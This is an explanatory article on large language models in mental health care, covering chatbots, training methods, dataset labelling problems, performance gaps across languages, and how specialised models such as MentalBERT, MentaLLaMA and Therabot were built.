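# Large language models for mental health: specialised models, eHealth uses and clinical risks

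## What language models are used for in mental health care

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model that does this well can also classify a passage, summarise it or hold a conversation, and all of these abilities have uses in mental health care. Researchers use LLMs to look for signs of depression in diaries, interviews and social media posts. Companies offer chatbots that lead a user through exercises from psychotherapy. Clinicians use LLMs to draft notes or to get a second opinion on a treatment. Some of these systems are specialised models, which developers have adapted to mental health through further training, added clinical components, or both. Many people, though, discuss their problems with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose general-purpose models have no special training for mental health.

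### Language and the shortage of care

Psychiatrists have few laboratory tests or scans to go by, so most of what they know about a patient comes from what the patient says and writes. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* that diagnosis, risk assessment, the bond between therapist and patient, and tracking a treatment's effect all depend on language. Some symptoms are features of speech, such as disorganised talk in psychosis or unusual talkativeness in mania. Software that processes text can therefore be used at almost any step of care, where its mistakes can also affect the patient.

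Demand for mental health care far exceeds supply. More than a billion people live with a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). The global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. High-income countries spend up to $65 per person a year on mental health, and low-income countries spend as little as four cents.

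*Service coverage for major depressive disorder* (Santomauro, Vos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 9.1% of people with major depression received "minimally adequate" treatment in 2021. The threshold was low: a month of medication plus four visits to a doctor, or eight psychotherapy visits with any professional. The figure was 27% in high-income countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, and it was below 5% in 90 countries. Estimates for individual poor countries are rough, because the surveys came from only 31 countries and a statistical model filled in the rest. People who reach a service may still not get enough treatment. In Belgium, 35.7% of people with an anxiety disorder received some treatment but only 11.2% received an adequate amount, according to *Mental health service coverage and gaps among adults in Europe*.

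These numbers are the main argument for trying chatbots, which cost little per conversation and are available at night. They show a need for care, but not whether chatbots meet it. Most of the research so far comes from English-language settings, while the shortage is worst in countries where many people speak other languages.

### How a model learns, and how people steer it

Pre-training is the first stage of building an LLM. The network processes enormous numbers of passages and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words, called tokens.) After "I have not been sleeping", "well" should get a high probability and "Portugal" a very low one. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right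 word slightly more probable next time. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters reflect grammar, many facts, and the ways people write about grief or panic. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its self-attention mechanism weighs each word against the others in the passage, so a "not" several words earlier can change how "hopeless" affects the prediction.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired task. A team building a depression detector might use a few thousand posts that clinicians have labelled. Developers also fine-tune models on pairs of requests and suitable replies, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

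Prompting guides a model without changing its parameters. The user, or the company running the product, writes instructions into the text that the model processes. Many chatbots have a system prompt, usually hidden from the user, which might instruct the model to act as a supportive listener and never to diagnose. Anyone can write a prompt in a minute, which explains how so many mental health chatbots appeared so quickly. But prompts control a model only loosely, because a small change in wording can change the answer. Models can also produce confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, because pre-training favours likely words over true ones.

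### Two questionnaires and a therapy

Researchers often judge a model's answer against a short questionnaire. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine items on symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of death or self-harm. Respondents rate how often each has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of up to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way, with seven items on anxiety and a maximum of 21. Clinicians commonly investigate further when someone scores 10 or more on either scale, but the score is not a diagnosis. Both scales were among the most common reference instruments in the 18 studies that *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* covers.

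Psychologists validated these scales with fixed wording, order and answer options. A chatbot that paraphrases the items or scatters them through a chat may change how people answer. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) therefore treats scores from conversational screeners as provisional until someone has compared the two formats.

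Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, is the treatment that chatbots most often imitate. In one standard exercise, a person writes down a negative thought, such as "I made a mistake at work, so I am useless". They then name the distortion in it, in this case a sweeping conclusion drawn from a single event, and work out a thought that fits the facts better. Because the steps follow a set order, CBT was a natural candidate for automation long before LLMs could write convincing text.

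### From scripts to generated replies

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a therapist by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and putting it into a stock reply. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, ELIZA responds to a user who mentions issues with their mother by asking the user to say more about her. Weizenbaum was surprised that people took comfort from the program. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* recounts that chatbot developers kept to decision trees and if-then rules for decades afterwards.

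Woebot and Wysa applied that method to CBT. Woebot's makers launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Staff wrote the lines in advance, and the user's input determined the next branch. A user in a low mood would describe a problem, confirm that the program had classified it correctly, and move on to a suitable exercise. The company could check every line before anyone saw it, but the conversation was rigid and repetitive, a weakness that *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* links to poor engagement.

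Researchers who wanted to detect mental illness often used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words blanked out of a sentence, using the text on both sides of the gap. It does not chat, but after fine-tuning it can label a text as, for example, "depressed" or "not depressed". BERT has 0.34 billion parameters. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Applications* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2024) gives one billion as the usual threshold for "large", but counts BERT as an LLM because of its influence. Of the 15 detection studies in that review, ten used BERT or a variant of it, and ten took their training data from social media. Specialised models followed, including MentalBERT and the generative model MentaLLaMA, which its developers built on Meta's Llama.

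Work on supportive dialogue went through a similar change. In *Before and After ChatGPT*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 146 technical studies from 2020 to May 2024. In the earlier studies, researchers typically trained a small network for one job and built the empathy in by hand, for instance by having the network mirror the speaker's emotion. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers increasingly started from a general-purpose model that could already converse. This made their systems more fluent and versatile but less predictable. The number of reviewed papers per year rose from nine in 2020 to 62 in 2023.

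*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared the scripted Woebot with a version that included an LLM. The trial gave 160 adults one of the two versions for two weeks. In the LLM version, software screened everything users typed before it reached the model and checked every reply before users saw it. Users confirmed that the program had interpreted their problem correctly 98% of the time with the LLM and 69% of the time with the script. Satisfaction and the sense of a bond with the program were about the same in both groups. The trial was too small and short to test whether either version improved symptoms. Woebot's company ran it and employed all its authors.

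Scripted mental health chatbots have given way to products that use generative AI. Woebot Health retired its scripted app on 30 June 2025, and *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) reports that the company cited regulatory difficulties as a key reason. Wysa now uses generative AI within a rule-based framework. Newer products, such as Slingshot AI's Ash and Ebb, from the meditation company Headspace, have used LLMs from the start. Research has also grown. A 2018 review of mental health chatbots found ten studies to include, and Torous and Cipriani estimate that there are now hundreds.

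### What researchers have tested

In the most recent review of this work, Leung and colleagues found 66 studies published between November 2022 and March 2026 that measured how general-purpose models performed on mental health care tasks. The table lists the review's six kinds of task, with the number of studies of each design.

| Task | What the model does | Studies | Vignette or simulation | Retrospective | Prospective |
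|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and diagnosis | Identifies a condition or estimates its severity from interviews, diaries or notes | 29 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Clinical decision support | Advises on prognosis, medication or urgency | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Treatment support | Holds therapy-like conversations, guides journaling, gives trainees feedback | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Documentation and monitoring | Summarises sessions, drafts discharge letters, extracts facts from records | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
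| Patient education | Answers questions about a condition or a medicine | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient engagement | Converses with people in distress, including in crisis scenarios | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, Leung and colleagues count 37 vignette or simulation studies, 22 retrospective ones and seven prospective ones. (The rows add up to 38 and 21, so they seem to have classed one study two ways.)

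A vignette is a constructed case, often a few paragraphs long, in which an expert has already selected the symptoms that matter, whereas a real patient may mention the decisive symptom late or never. Retrospective studies are a harder test because they use real records or transcripts, but the model answers after the fact and its answer affects nobody. Only prospective studies observe a model and a person interacting live, and even those seven include research interviews and a simulated training exercise. Leung and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for documentation and low for every other task. Screening accuracy varied so widely between studies that the pooled figures cannot predict how a model would perform in a new clinic.

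The review by Leung and colleagues left out fine-tuned models, models that look up material in an outside database, and self-help outside clinical care. Many people use chatbots for such self-help, including roughly a fifth of American adolescents and young adults in one national survey cited by Golden and Aboujaoude. A second review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026), included fine-tuned models and found a similar reliance on indirect tests. Of its 41 studies, 31 concerned diagnosis, and only 13 checked a model against clinicians' assessments of real patients. The others used substitutes such as vignettes, examination questions or social media posts.

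### The concerns as they stood in 2024

Guo and colleagues' review summarises the concerns of the early period. It covers 40 studies up to April 2024, all but one of which used BERT, a BERT variant or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The review therefore describes older systems, though several of its points are less outdated than the models.

Guo and colleagues found few datasets labelled by qualified clinicians, and fewer still in languages other than English. They also judged the models' output unreliable. In one of their studies, ChatGPT's advice on medication changed substantially when the researchers reworded the question, and some of its suggestions were inappropriate.

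A third problem was opacity. Nobody can easily trace how a large neural network arrives at an answer. Outside researchers also did not fully know the training data, methods and updates behind commercial models such as GPT-4, so a model could change between two experiments without their knowing why.

Sending a patient's words to a company's servers also exposes them to leaks. Patients and therapists might trust a chatbot's advice more than its quality warrants. Patients might rely on it because it is cheap and convenient, and therapists might let it replace their own judgement. There was no agreed ethical framework, and no settled way to hold anyone accountable when something went wrong. Guo and colleagues concluded that the risks of clinical use might well exceed the benefits at that point, and that LLMs should not replace professional care.

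Newer models have eased some of these concerns. Guo and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 gave a much more pessimistic outlook for depression than GPT-4 or human professionals did, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. Early chatbots lost track of long conversations, while later models can process far more text at once. Better models do little for privacy, however, because a leaked confession does the same damage however good the reply was. Over-reliance could even grow as replies become more convincing.

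Generative AI in mental health used to lack an evaluation framework, but by 2026 Golden and Aboujaoude could compare seven, including their own. The seven overlap heavily on safety but differ on how to score it. Only the teams that wrote the frameworks had tried them out, if anyone had.

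## Training data, expert labels and the shortage of languages

A dataset for detecting mental illness pairs texts with labels, such as "depression" or "no depression". Developers train a model to reproduce those labels, so a good model will also reproduce any mistakes in them. In 2024, Guo and colleagues found too few labels from qualified clinicians, and this is still a central weakness of the data. Text is abundant, but it is hard to find out which of the people who wrote it were ill.

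Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, built a fairly careful dataset to study how people write before and after they announce a diagnosis on Reddit. They searched the site's 2024 posts for 41 phrases, such as "my psychiatrist said I have", along with a mental health term. This gave them 83,140 users, whose posting histories came to 6.2 million posts. After dropping users with fewer than 20 posts and applying strict text rules to select one first-person disclosure per person, they had 739 users across eight conditions. No clinician examined these people for the study, so Ma and colleagues treat the label as a record of something a person did on social media, not as a verified illness.

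### Where the text comes from

Gong, Dai and colleagues catalogue 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025 in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*. Reddit and Twitter (now X) are the main sources. Posts are easy to collect, and people write them without a researcher present. But the sample is skewed because the people who post tend to be young, English-speaking and willing to discuss their health in public. Company policy also affects what researchers can study. Work on anxiety moved from Twitter to Reddit partly because Twitter limited access to its data.

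Clinical interviews are better evidence about a person than social media posts, because they usually come with a questionnaire score or a clinician's rating. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 text datasets from outside social media. Of the clinical datasets, 48% are interviews and 39% are health records. Many of the interview datasets have fewer than 200 entries, and researchers often reuse the same few. Of the 33 depression studies reviewed in *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten used some version of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Its extended version has only 275 interviews, so a quirk of a few hundred participants can affect many studies.

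Health records exist in larger numbers and contain diagnoses by professionals, but they are written in the clinician's words. A model trained on discharge summaries therefore learns how doctors describe depression, which is of limited help in interpreting a patient's diary. Therapy transcripts would be most useful for developing a chatbot, but they are among the hardest texts to get because sessions are confidential. Puspo and colleagues list one set of online therapy chats, with 882 entries, and one set of messages from a telemedicine service.

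Experts can write example cases or dialogues instead. This protects patients, but it is slow, and invented cases tend to be tidier than real conversations. An LLM can produce dialogues far faster by playing the patient, the therapist or both. To create this synthetic data, the developer writes a severity label into the prompt, and the model generates text to match. Somebody still has to check that the text fits the label. Generated patients also have only the symptoms and phrases that the model already associates with the illness.

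### What a stand-in label measures

Researchers who cannot examine people often use a stand-in, meaning some visible behaviour that they treat as a sign of a diagnosis. Two common ones are membership of a forum about a disorder and a public statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how well such labels work for schizophrenia. They trained classifiers on three groups of Twitter users, each with a matched comparison group:

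- 861 followers of an American support organisation for schizophrenia
- 412 people who had announced a schizophrenia diagnosis
- 153 people whose announcements two clinicians had judged to be genuine

The clinicians read announcements by 635 people, along with the ten posts before and after each one, and accepted 153 of those people (about a quarter) into the group.

Ernala and colleagues then tested the three classifiers on 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 people without one. The classifiers had done well on the kind of data they were trained on, but they did poorly on the patients. The one trained on followers did worst and the one trained on clinician-checked announcements did best, but a classifier trained on patients' own posts did better than all three. The three were trained on Twitter data and the patients' data came from Facebook, which may explain part of the drop.

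The followers of a support organisation include relatives, clinicians and other charities, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise people who take an interest in schizophrenia rather than people who have it. Labels based on users' announcements of a diagnosis include jokes, mistakes and old diagnoses, and miss everyone who keeps quiet or has never seen a doctor. Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal these labelling errors, because the test users usually carry the same kind of label as the training users. Even sincere announcements can mislead, and *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) points out that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

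A stand-in label also gives little information about when a person was ill. In Ma and colleagues' data, the language of distress peaked in the month before the announcement for six of the eight conditions, and it remained visible for the year afterwards. It peaked earlier for post-traumatic stress disorder and borderline personality disorder. A dataset that gives someone's whole posting history a single label mixes these periods.

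*MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected posts by 46,025 users of the Chinese platform Weibo, covering seven disorders and a control group, and compared them with an English-language Twitter dataset. The text often differed more between platforms than between disorders. If a team takes its "ill" users from one site and its "healthy" users from another, the model may learn only to tell the sites apart.

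Gong and colleagues argue that these errors are not random, because willingness to disclose varies with stigma, access to care, demographic group and the customs of each platform. A larger dataset with the same bias will therefore not cancel them out, and will still miss the same people.

### Human labels and Cohen's kappa

Labels can also come from people who read the texts. Researchers can hire crowd workers online by the task, cheaply enough for several to label each post and vote. Trained laypeople have labelled more of the existing datasets than experts have, according to reviews cited in *Using large language models for extracting and pre-annotating texts on mental health* (Koltcov, Surkov and colleagues, 2024). Expert labels come from qualified clinicians, who can diagnose a person they interview but can only judge what a post expresses when they read one.

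Researchers check human labels by having two people label the same texts. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two annotators who guess will also agree some of the time. They will agree very often if almost every text belongs in the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

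Suppose two clinicians label 100 posts. Both choose "depressed" for 20 posts and "not depressed" for 60, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each clinician chose "depressed" for 30 posts, so by chance both would choose it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and both would choose "not depressed" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.58. Cohen's κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means that 80% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

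The two clinicians who checked schizophrenia announcements for Ernala and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81, but this covers only the choice between "genuine" and "noisy" and leaves out the hardest cases, which they could mark "maybe". *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) reports two very different values from one project, which labelled members of online communities as improving or not. Two researchers who looked for phrases such as "therapy is helping" reached 0.89 on a sample of 200 posts. But when volunteers with a background in mental health informatics judged improvement for themselves, their majority vote agreed with the phrase-based labels at only 0.52. People can apply a rule consistently even when it misses much of what they want to measure.

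Koltcov and colleagues report raw agreement instead. Their two experts agreed on 97% to 99% of answers about whether a text discussed a given disorder. The questions covered seven disorders, so most answers were probably "no". If each expert said "yes" to 5% of the texts, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance, and 97% agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.7.

It is often unclear who labelled the data. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, used eight datasets in six languages and list four of them as expert-labelled. Two other reviews, which share authors with theirs, describe two of those four differently. Puspo and colleagues report that the labels for one, a set of Thai blog posts, came from a keyword search. Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data*,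 report that graduate students labelled the other, a Bengali set.

### Why expert labels are scarce

A team that wants clinical labels needs patients' consent, approval from an ethics board, annotator training and many hours from clinicians, who are already in short supply. Many finished datasets are not shared because of confidentiality. In Puspo and colleagues' review, none of the freely downloadable English datasets comes from a clinic. The usual compromise is a data use agreement, under which researchers apply for access and accept conditions.

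Experts also disagree, or cannot judge at all. When Koltcov and colleagues showed their two experts 140 messages from Russian forums and social networks, the experts set aside two-thirds as irrelevant, mostly replies to other users that made little sense without the rest of the thread. Experts often disagree on some questions even when the text is complete. Koltcov and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts differed widely over whether AI-written replies were psychologically useful. A second or third expert can settle such disputes, but each adds to the cost.

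### How much is lost outside English

In Puspo and colleagues' review, 62.2% of the datasets are in English and 17.8% in Chinese. They found none in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or labelled data. Bucur and colleagues searched for social media datasets in languages other than English and found 108, in 25 languages. Of these, 25 are in Chinese, 11 in Arabic, 10 in Spanish and one in French. Researchers can freely download only 23 of the 108. Self-declared diagnoses are especially poor labels where stigma keeps people from naming their condition, because many ill people then appear in the dataset as healthy.

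Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, measured how well models judge depression in four languages. They started from 12 clinically validated descriptions of fictional patients, each with a score on a standard depression questionnaire. For each language, they changed only the patient's nationality and the language of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of therapist, then interviewed every patient, which produced 60 short sessions per language. For each of the 66 possible pairs of patients, five LLM judges, including GPT-4o-mini, read both patients' sessions and decided who was more depressed. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, excluding ties.

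| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.2 | 84.6 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 80.3 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 65.4 | 45.5 |

Every judge did best in English. The three small models, with about eight billion parameters each, lost the most accuracy in Hindi and Bengali, and Llama3-8B did no better than chance in Bengali. The mistakes also became more serious. All of DeepSeek-R1-8B's errors in English confused patients in the same severity category, but more than three-quarters of its errors in Bengali confused patients in different categories. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, GPT-4o-mini's gap between English and Bengali is two pairs out of 66. Current models may do better than these.

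The experiment cannot show whether the judges misread the Bengali sessions or the sessions failed to express the intended severity. The second possibility matters to anyone who wants to use synthetic data to cover more languages. Xu and Abdullah left the rest of each patient description in English, with a life history written for an English-speaking setting. They also cite earlier studies in which models gave characters stereotyped emotions based on nationality. They conclude that developers need to check the generated dialogues in each language, even when the original descriptions have passed clinical review.

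A model can have similar overall accuracy in two languages but underestimate severity more often in one of them. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of depression severity in English and Chinese. Accuracy was low in both, at 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese. But the model underestimated severity only in Chinese in 43 cases, and only in English in 11. The tendency to avoid the higher ratings was strongest for the more severe cases. A screening service that relied on such a model would be more likely to overlook seriously ill people who wrote in Chinese.

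### Translation and other remedies

Translation is the cheapest remedy for the shortage of data in languages other than English. A team can translate an English dataset into the target language for training, or translate users' posts into English for an English model. However, Bucur and colleagues describe a study by Zahran and colleagues in which LLMs did better on original Arabic texts than on their English translations.

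Raihan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of translation more broadly. They translated their eight datasets into English and back, then compared results on the two versions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.06 on every dataset. Yet the quality of the translations varied widely. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the Portuguese texts scored 0.86 after the round trip and the Spanish ones 0.36. Real losses would hardly be so uniform, and Raihan and colleagues describe the drop as varying by language. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much translation reduces performance.

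Translation is likely to lose some information because people in many cultures describe distress through idioms that have no equivalent in a diagnostic manual. *Nervios*, a term in Latin American communities, literally means "nerves" and covers emotional and bodily symptoms. It often occurs with anxiety and mood disorders but is not the same as either. Translating it as "anxiety" removes the bodily part, while "nerves" gives an English model a much weaker signal. Elsewhere, people may mention pain or tiredness because these are more acceptable than sadness. Bucur and colleagues cite research in which users in the United States, Britain and Canada wrote about distress in more clinical terms than users in India, Malaysia and the Philippines.

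Frequent use of "I" is one of the best-known signs of depression in English text, but researchers have not found the same link in Chinese or Romanian, where speakers can leave out the subject. Translating such text into English requires adding the missing pronouns, which introduces a sign of depression that was not in the original.

Multilingual models avoid translation by learning from many languages at once, so labelled examples in English can help with Spanish. According to Bucur and colleagues, general multilingual models such as XLM-RoBERTa often do worse than models built for a single language, such as BERTimbau for Brazilian Portuguese. But single-language models exist mainly for languages with plenty of text.

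Another option is pre-annotation, in which a model sorts the texts first and people check or correct the result. Koltcov and colleagues tested the sorting step in Russian, a language with ample text but very little labelled mental health data. They collected 64,404 messages about seven conditions and took the labels from thread titles, hashtags and keywords. These labels identify the topic of a discussion, not the author's diagnosis. They then had four small open models classify each message by topic, two using the Russian text and two using an English translation.

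Without further training, the models were right at most 19% of the time, or 22% after a filter had removed irrelevant messages. Fine-tuning on about 26,000 messages raised the best result to 64%. That is only six percentage points better than always answering "depression", which was the topic of 58% of the test messages. The fine-tuned models had an average F1 of 0.73 for depression but only 0.06 for paranoia, the rarest topic. Reading the original Russian gave a small advantage of one or two percentage points in the closest comparison, which was between two versions of the same model family.

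The results were more encouraging when human experts checked 140 messages. The experts considered a third of them relevant, and on those the best model's labels matched theirs 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the users' own labels. The sample was fewer than 50 messages, but the result suggests that a model can usefully sort texts that are clear enough for a person to judge. For less clear texts, Koltcov and colleagues recommend showing annotators the surrounding messages and the question that started the thread.

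## How specialised models are built

Few developers build a mental health model from scratch, because pre-training a large network takes more text and computing power than most hospitals, universities or start-ups have. They usually adapt a general-purpose model instead. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for medicine. Some developers continue the pre-training on text from the field. Others train the model on examples of the answers they want, or on therapy conversations. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and build clinical software around it.

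### Continued pre-training: MentalBERT

In continued pre-training, a developer takes a trained model and continues its original training task on new text. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built MentalBERT this way. They collected 13.7 million sentences from Reddit communities on subjects such as depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. Starting from BERT's existing parameters, they trained it further to fill in blanked-out words in those sentences. They did the same with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on more text, to produce MentalRoBERTa.

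Training MentalBERT to predict missing words requires no human labelling, because the missing word is itself the correct answer, and it took only about eight days on four graphics processors. This training adjusts how the model represents mental health vocabulary, but MentalBERT, like BERT, still needs fine-tuning before it can detect anything. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) points out that each task needs its own labels and its own trained copy of the model. On *MHQA* (2025), a multiple-choice test of mental health knowledge, MentalRoBERTa answered 24.1% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, about what guessing among four options would give, and 75.0% afterwards.

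Ji and colleagues fine-tuned their models and several others on eight detection datasets. MentalRoBERTa had a higher F1 score than plain RoBERTa on six of them, but five of those gains were 1.2 points or less out of 100. It did slightly worse on the other two. Training on the wrong kind of specialist text lowered scores more. On one depression dataset, ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, scored 75.4, while ordinary BERT scored 88.5.

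MentalBERT covers only English. Other teams have since repeated the procedure for other languages. *MentalMARBERT* (2026) does this for Arabic and also describes a Chinese version that outperformed eight other models across six tasks.

### Instruction tuning: MentaLLaMA

MentalBERT's descendants return a label and nothing else. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentalLaMA*, wanted a model that would also give reasons, so they trained one on written questions and answers. Hardly any existing dataset contained explanations, and paying experts to write them was expensive. They therefore had ChatGPT write most of them:

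1. They gathered posts and labels from ten existing datasets, which covered eight tasks such as detecting depression or identifying a cause of stress.
2. Experts wrote an instruction for each dataset and 35 sample explanations, 350 in all.
3. For every post, ChatGPT received the instruction, two expert samples for each possible label, the post and its existing label. It then wrote an explanation of the label.
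4. Where ChatGPT disagreed with the label it had received, experts checked the case and corrected the label or the explanation.
5. A set of rules turned each case into a question that contained the post and an answer that gave the label, then the explanation.

The result was the Interpretable Mental Health Instruction (IMHI) dataset, with about 105,000 examples. Yang and colleagues used 72,095 of them to train Meta's Llama 2 and kept the rest for choosing the best version and for testing. For each example, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

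L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, including the post, and y is the reference answer of T tokens. The token at position t is y_t, and y_<t is all the answer's tokens before it. The term p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the question and the correct answer so far. The sum Σ adds the logarithms for positions 1 to T. Logarithms of probabilities below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive.

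If the next token should be "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total loss over all examples.

The formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so here too the model learns the errors in the labels. A label takes up only a few tokens, while an explanation may take dozens, so most of the sum covers the wording of the explanation. Much of what MentaLLaMA learned was therefore how to write like ChatGPT.

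The table compares the largest MentaLLaMA model, which has 13 billion parameters, with other models from the same period. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given a few worked examples in the prompt but no further training. Scores are weighted F1, an average across labels that gives common labels more weight, scaled from 0 to 100.

| Task and dataset | MentalRoBERTa | MentaLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
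| Depression (DR) | 94.2 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 82.0 |
| Depression (CLP) | 69.7 | 52.6 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 81.8 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Loneliness | 85.3 | 85.1 | 58.8 | 72.9 |
| Which disorder, Reddit (SWMH) | 72.2 | 71.7 | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| Which disorder, Twitter (T-SID) | 89.0 | 75.3 | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| Cause of stress (SAD) | 68.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 55.7 |
| Cause of depression or suicidal thoughts (CAMS) | 47.6 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
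| Aspects of wellness (MultiWD) | – | 75.1 | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Interpersonal risk factors (IRF) | – | 76.5 | 43.3 | 51.8 |

MentaLLaMA did better than GPT-4 on eight of the ten datasets. MentalRoBERTa has less than a hundredth as many parameters as MentaLLaMA, yet it beat MentaLLaMA on all eight datasets for which it has a score. The small model was the better choice for a fixed classification task with plenty of labelled examples. MentaLLaMA's advantage was that one model could handle every task and answer in words.

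The gap between the trained and untrained models is widest on the Twitter dataset, and the labels may explain much of it. They were generated automatically, and ChatGPT agreed with fewer than 70% of them even when Yang and colleagues included the label in the prompt. A fine-tuned model can learn the quirks of the labelling procedure and so outscore a model that judges each post by its content, which is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the label.

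Yang and colleagues also trained a version of MentaLLaMA without four of the datasets and tested it on those four. It scored 70.7 on the Twitter data and 65.5 on interpersonal risk factors, well above ChatGPT without examples (33.3 and 41.3). The two were level on stress, but MentaLLaMA scored lower on the causes of depression or suicidal thoughts (27.2 against 33.9). Instruction tuning therefore carries over to new tasks to some extent, though less reliably than training on the task itself.

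Training MentaLLaMA took modest computing power, with four high-end Nvidia processors making ten passes through the data. Producing the examples takes more resources, and Yang and colleagues could build their set only because other teams had already labelled the posts. Tuning of this kind changes the form of a model's answers and the boundaries between its labels, but adds little knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that MentaLLaMA lacked expertise that ChatGPT had.

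### Training on therapy material: Therabot and Ash

A chatbot that conducts therapy needs examples of whole conversations, and the choice of examples matters because the model comes to imitate them. Dartmouth College researchers, who have been developing the chatbot Therabot since 2019, discarded two sets of training data. According to The Daily Beast, when they trained it on self-help forums, it produced despairing statements like those of the people who post there. In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, a developer says they then switched to thousands of videos made for teaching psychotherapists, with real or acted patients. The Daily Beast reports that training on psychotherapy transcripts gave the program therapists' bad habits, such as quickly blaming a problem on the user's relationship with a parent.

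The Therabot team then made its own dialogues. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes an original training set based on the best current evidence on psychotherapy and CBT. In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, lead developer Nick Jacobson told Hepburn that more than 100 people had put 100,000 hours into the project.

For the version in their clinical trial, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, lists them as 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, respectively, tuned with QLoRA. This technique compresses the original parameters and keeps them fixed while training a much smaller set of added ones. This lets a university tune a model that would otherwise need far more hardware. Jacobson said the team reuses the same data when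 better base models appear, which keeps the chatbot's manner fairly stable.

In Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who began the project with Jacobson, gives a different account, saying that the team trained its own model "from scratch". For the trial version, that can be true of the dialogues but not of the underlying networks.

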